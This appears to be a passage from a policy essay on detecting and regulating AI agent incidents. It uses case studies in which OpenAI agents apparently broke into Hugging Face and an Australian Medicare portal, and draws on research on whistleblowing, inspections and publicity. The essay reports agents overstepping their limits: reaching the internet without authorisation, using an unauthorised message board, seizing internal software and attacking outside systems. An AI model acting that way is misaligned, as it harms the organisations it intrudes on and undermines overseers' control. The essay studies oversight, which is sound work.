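No regulator noticed any of these incidents first. The AI Security Institute did make an important finding about a model's abilities, but it didn't detect the misconduct itself. OpenAI (2026) cited the institute's results in its first statement on the Hugging Face attack and said the incident implied that such abilities work in real-world settings. The institute couldn't have learned from a capability test that OpenAI's agents were already using those abilities against another company.

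### The victim and the culprit each had half the evidence

Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring, which uses AI models to pick out real threats from security records. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a freely available model on its own computers. A hospital or a small charity might not have had the staff to do the same.

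Hugging Face could see the attack but didn't know whose model was behind it. The model was OpenAI's, but OpenAI hadn't noticed what it was doing. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later, OpenAI was alerted to unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July, the two companies compared their findings and realised that they were looking at the same credentials.

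OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate but flattering, because according to OpenAI's later technical report, the alert was triggered by the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to realise that it was responsible. Hugging Face's own investigation turned up the name of an OpenAI server, but a more careful attacker might not have left that lead.

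### Staff who saw it and carried on

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. The technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give this sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
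- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI took it offline, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

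The models usually combine detecting a violation and acting on it into one probability, d. People and software at OpenAI detected quite a lot, but no one stopped the tests in response. An outside inspector who tested the finished models would probably have learned nothing about this. An inspector with the right to read the alerts and ask why the test of 27 June was still running might have prevented the attack, and reading a log of alerts costs far less than designing a new test. However, this requires the developer to be monitoring its agents already. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe, but it had not switched them on for these tests.

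The outside investigation was also limited in scope. METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May and the alert of 27 June. A regulator with the power to investigate could have chosen its own dates.

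### Ninety-seven days in Australia

The Medicare case took much longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and on 19 June the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

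| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has noticed | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI knows, but Australia doesn't | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The news travels from Services Australia to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The government knows, but the public doesn't | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff found it about 36 hours later in a daily sweep. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better. But the longest stage came before either OpenAI or the government knew about the intrusion. Services Australia never detected it on its own, and Albanese said the government would also investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

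The warning also seems to have been wrong on one point. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but OpenAI's statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). OpenAI may have learned more in between, but a government that relied on the first message would have been wrong about what it needed to protect.

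OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review older records of billions of agent runs. Without Hugging Face's monitoring, Australia might still not know about the intrusion. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, an alarm at one victim set off a patrol, which found intrusions at other victims that hadn't raised any alarm.

### Getting developers to report themselves

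The agent broke no current Australian law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Developers can currently decide whether to disclose such incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report such incidents.

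In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review and announced a new regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The regulator would be able to evaluate models and impose penalties under legislation planned for 2027. Despite headlines about mandatory reporting, the review recommended only that the government "consider" making reports mandatory and time-bound, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

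Head Topics adds that companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties. The discount must be large enough that reporting costs a developer less than hiding. If the penalty is 1.5 and someone else has a 20 per cent chance of discovering a hidden incident, hiding it costs the developer 0.3 on average, so it will report only if reporting costs less than that. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a fine just below this average makes offenders report without weakening deterrence, since offending costs them almost as much as before. The regulator also saves the cost of looking for them.

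A discount gives developers less reason to search for incidents they don't yet know about. A developer that never examines its old records has nothing to report, and it pays nothing if nobody else notices the incidents. Mandatory reporting therefore needs a duty to monitor agents and keep the records, and someone has to check that developers fulfil it.

### The cases nobody noticed

The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many incidents there were or which watchdog is best at finding them. Suppose agents break into 100 companies with good monitoring, which notice half of the intrusions, and 1,000 companies with poor monitoring, which notice 1 per cent. The public record will contain 50 intrusions at well-monitored companies and 10 at poorly monitored ones. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that agents mostly attack well-monitored companies and that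 victims usually notice.

The table shows that both the victim and the developer can miss an incident for weeks, and that developers can find incidents by searching for them. It also shows that a regulator's silence is not evidence of safety.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024) that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. More old frauds came to light at these companies than at others, and Dyck and colleagues based their estimate on the difference.

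OpenAI's search of its records was a similar burst of scrutiny and also uncovered old cases. But the company caused the incidents, ran the search and decided what to publish. A regulator could produce a better estimate by having an independent team search a random sample of every leading developer's records for the same months.

### Who exposes corporate fraud?

The best-known study of who detects misconduct is also by Dyck, Morse and Zingales. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) examines 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and traces who first exposed each one.

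| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other bodies outside financial regulation | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Dyck and colleagues found that the SEC exposed fewer of the frauds they studied than journalists did, even though preventing such frauds was its main job. No group exposed more than a fifth. The researchers explain this partly by the fact that employees and industry regulators come across information in their ordinary work that an investor would have to search for.

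Money also mattered. In health care, employees who reveal fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Without a reward, employees stand to lose more than they gain by speaking up. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee was named, that person said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job.

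These figures don't translate directly to AI. The sample came from lawsuits by shareholders, who had lost money and had lawyers looking for cases. When an AI agent harms a stranger, there may be no such group. The SEC's low share of detections also doesn't measure how much fraud it deterred, because the study counts only frauds that happened.

### Do inspections work?

To measure prevention, researchers have to compare companies that inspectors visited with similar ones that they didn't. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random, which allowed such a comparison. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson matched 409 of these inspected workplaces with 409 that the agency could have picked but didn't. Injuries at the inspected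 workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that the companies lost jobs or sales.

A larger experiment in India had a more disappointing result. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where they had also run their audit experiment. From 960 industrial plants, they randomly chose a group to be inspected twice as often and assigned the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more often than the others.

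The reason seems to be that the regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme polluters, while most random visits went to other plants. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. But the regulator often had poor information about which plants were worst, so better monitoring would have helped it choose which to inspect.

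These results qualify the earlier case for a guaranteed minimum of random checks. Such a minimum stops a regulator from neglecting its job, but the checks deter developers only if penalties follow. With four or five leading developers, an AI regulator wouldn't need to choose which company to visit. It would still have to choose among billions of runs inside each company, and complaints, alerts and tips from staff could help it decide which ones to check.

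### One press release, 210 inspections

The strongest evidence that publicity works comes from another study of workplace safety, Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). In 2009 America's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with large penalties, usually those above about $40,000. A workplace just above this cutoff is much like one just below it, except that it gets the bad publicity. Johnson used this to isolate the effect of a press release on nearby workplaces in the same industry.

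After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces within five kilometres, and injuries fell as well. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. His evidence suggests that employers mainly feared how their own workers would react. This fear might be even stronger among AI developers, whose researchers can easily find jobs with a rival.

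A regulator cannot replace inspections with press releases, because each OSHA release described violations that an inspector had found. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 inspections a year, and five of them lead to press releases that each have the same effect as 210 inspections. The total effect equals that of 2,050 inspections. If the agency halves its inspections, it will also find about half as many serious violations to publicise, so the total falls to about 1,025. Publicity makes each inspection more valuable, which is a reason to do more of them.

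Newspapers also seem to restrain companies that inspectors already visit. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022), by Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter, examines facilities owned by listed American companies before and after a local newspaper closed. Violations rose by 1.1 per cent after a closure and penalties by 15.2 per cent, which may mean that misconduct became more serious rather than much more common.

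Heese and colleagues could count only violations that federal agencies had detected and penalised. If newspapers also give those agencies tips, a newspaper's closure would reduce the number of violations on record, so the true effect of closures could be larger than the measured one. In AI, too, the press and the regulator depend on each other. The European Commission has sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and reporters have written about the Commission's questions to developers.

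The media models described earlier mostly treat a commentator's investigation as separate from the regulator's. These studies suggest adding a link between the two, so that cutting the regulator's checks also makes commentators less accurate. A government that saved money on inspectors because the press was reporting accurately might then make that reporting less accurate.

### What the law offers employees

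Staff at OpenAI saw the first signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Relying on employees is probably the cheapest way to detect misconduct, since they already have access that outsiders would need a law to get. The table compares how three governments protect whistleblowers.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | General labour law; the RAISE Act adds no protection of its own |
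| Who has protection | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and some contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
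| Where they can report it | The employer or an authority; the public under stricter conditions | The attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | A public body, usually after trying to tell the employer |
| Reward | None | None | None |

The EU's directive also shifts the burden of proof. A company that dismisses someone who has made a report has to show that it had another reason. But the directive works through the laws of member states, and most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, so an engineer in San Francisco who writes to the AI Office can't count on a European court to protect their job.

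California's law applies in the right place but protects few people. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who saw OpenAI's agents exchanging messages in late May might not have been responsible for managing safety risks, and could hardly have shown that the messages posed such a danger. California's general labour law protects more employees, but mainly when they report a violation of law, and it isn't clear that anyone had violated one. New York's law would have suited this case better because it also covers dangers to the public.

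SB 53 also requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously inside the company and to keep them informed about its response. That might have helped OpenAI in May, when what one team knew didn't reach the leaders who needed it.

Very little is known about how often employees use these protections. The AI Office opened an anonymous, encrypted reporting channel in November 2025 but doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received. California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures every year, starting in 2027. In their accounts of the 2026 incidents, neither the companies nor the governments credit a whistleblower with revealing one.

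The best-known complaint by AI employees came before California passed SB 53 and the EU's whistleblower directive covered the AI Act. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had told the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements illegally discouraged people from contacting regulators. They could go to the SEC because its protections cover attempts to silence people about breaches of securities law, but an unsafe model doesn't necessarily breach that law. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect people who report a wider range of AI dangers.

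The health care figures suggest that a reward would persuade more employees to come forward. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. At 10 per cent, the EU's maximum fine on a developer with a turnover of $65 billion would earn an employee $195 million, more than enough to make up for a lost career. But a reward that depends on a large fine could tempt an employee who notices a small problem to wait until it becomes a big one. To avoid that, a government could pay a fixed sum for the first useful report, whether or not a fine follows.
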